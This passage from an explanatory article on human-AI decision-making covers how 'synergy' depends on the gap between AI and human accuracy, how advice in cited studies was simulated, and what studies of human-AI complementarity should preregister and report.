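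The differences in synergy are much less certain. If the team's lead over the advice varied between questions as much as it did between photographs in the skin cancer study, each synergy figure would have a standard error of about 5 points. Synergy can also change sign with the choice of baseline. The table uses a starting accuracy averaged over everyone, including people whose advice carried a human label. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) lists 68 people whose accuracy rose from 63.7% to 75.5% on the art task. Those figures would put them 1.1 points below the advice instead of 0.9 above it.

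The accuracy gap doesn't explain the pattern, because it was widest on art, at about 11 points, and synergy was also highest there. Participants' beliefs about the AI may have contributed. They thought an AI would do better than the average person on art, and they changed their response 52% of the time. They thought people would do better on sarcasm, and changed their response only 34% of the time.

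Guo and colleagues suggest that people gain more from advice when it contains more information that their own answers lack. They estimate the amount of this information by how much an ideal decision-maker could gain by adding the advice to people's first answers. The art task ranks first and the sarcasm task second on both this measure and people's actual gain. The census task ranks above the cities task on the measure but below it on actual gain, and four tasks are too few to test the idea.

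Guo and colleagues also describe the advice as coming from a classifier, but on these four tasks it was simulated. Vodrahalli and colleagues averaged the answers of about 50 earlier participants, then shifted half of these averages at random towards or away from the right answer. Advice made from human answers is probably wrong on many of the same questions that people get wrong, which leaves less room for synergy. In a fifth task, dermatologists judged whether to biopsy a skin lesion, with advice from a real image classifier. The advice raised their accuracy from 67.6% to 74.0%, but the classifier alone scored 83.3%, so the synergy was −9.3 points.

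### Planning a study that readers can check

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the accuracy gap by varying the AI's accuracy within one task, using the sets of real errors described earlier, and can then publish a curve of synergy against the gap. The following curve extends the earlier example of people who score 84% alone, with independent errors and a resolution rate of 0.70.

| AI's accuracy | 70% | 75% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
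|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | −14 | −9 | 0 | +6 | +11 |
| Synergy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +5.4 | +1.6 | −1.6 |

A study that paired people with an equally accurate AI would report only the 5.4-point gain. If it reported the whole curve of gains across accuracy gaps, a hospital whose program is 6 points more accurate than its doctors could look up that gap and see that it should expect a much smaller gain. A curve measured in practice would probably be less regular than this one.

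Researchers can vary the case mix in the same study. Three levels of AI accuracy and two shares of positive cases make six sets of cases. If each set had its own aided group and its own unaided group, the study would need 12 groups. Eight are enough if one unaided group for each share of positive cases judges cases from the whole pool, and the researchers weight its answers to match each set. The two shares need separate unaided groups because people search differently when positive cases are rare.

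A curve over the gap still leaves out other properties of the AI. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which has the same main title as the 2019 paper on error boundaries, every AI was 66% accurate, but the AIs differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the chance that an AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Their estimate implies that raising the AUC from 0.6 to 0.8 adds about 4 points of synergy.

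Guo and colleagues held the AI's accuracy constant in a preregistered experiment on house prices. One AI used two features of the houses that participants could not interpret, and the other used only features that they could. The AI with the extra features reduced participants' errors by 6.2 percentage points, and the other reduced them by 6.0. With a new explanation that highlighted where the AI added information, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3. A curve therefore applies to one model and one form of advice, and researchers should publish the AUC with the curve.

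Preregistration means posting the study plan publicly before collecting the data. For these studies, the plan should describe any use of pilot results and give the rule for selecting cases, ideally written as a short program that draws them from a named pool.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter threshold for new causal claims, p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This requires about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting an effect. A comparison that needed 140 people per group would need about 240, so a researcher with a fixed budget may have to test fewer points on the curve.

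Trial-level data, with one row for every answer, would let readers do most of the checks themselves. For the study by Xu and colleagues, readers could reweight the result, resample it and compare early videos with late ones if they had the annotator, video, difficulty, position and F1 of each submission, and each AI's F1 on each video. Later reviews need such files too. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of AI help in finding lung nodules, says that its confidence intervals are probably too narrow because none of the pooled studies reported results for each reader and case.

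Vodrahalli and colleagues have shown that sharing answers to individual questions is feasible. The Stanford AIMS catalogue entry *HAIID* lists their data, with answers from 1,126 people to 152 questions, under a licence that allows reuse.

The table below lists what a paper on complementarity should report.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| AI accuracy | On the whole pool, on the cases shown, and as stated to participants |
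| Case selection | The pool, the rule, the date of registration and any use of pilot results |
| Right answers | Who decided them, and whether those people had seen the AI's output |
| Kinds of case | Accuracy of human, AI and team on each kind, with its share in the study and in deployment |
| Synergy | The value at each accuracy gap, with an interval that covers both people and cases |
| Instructions | The exact wording, and when participants learned the right answers |
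| Time | Synergy by block, and how the order of cases was set |
| Data | One row per answer: participant, case, position, AI's answer and confidence, first answer, final answer, right answer |
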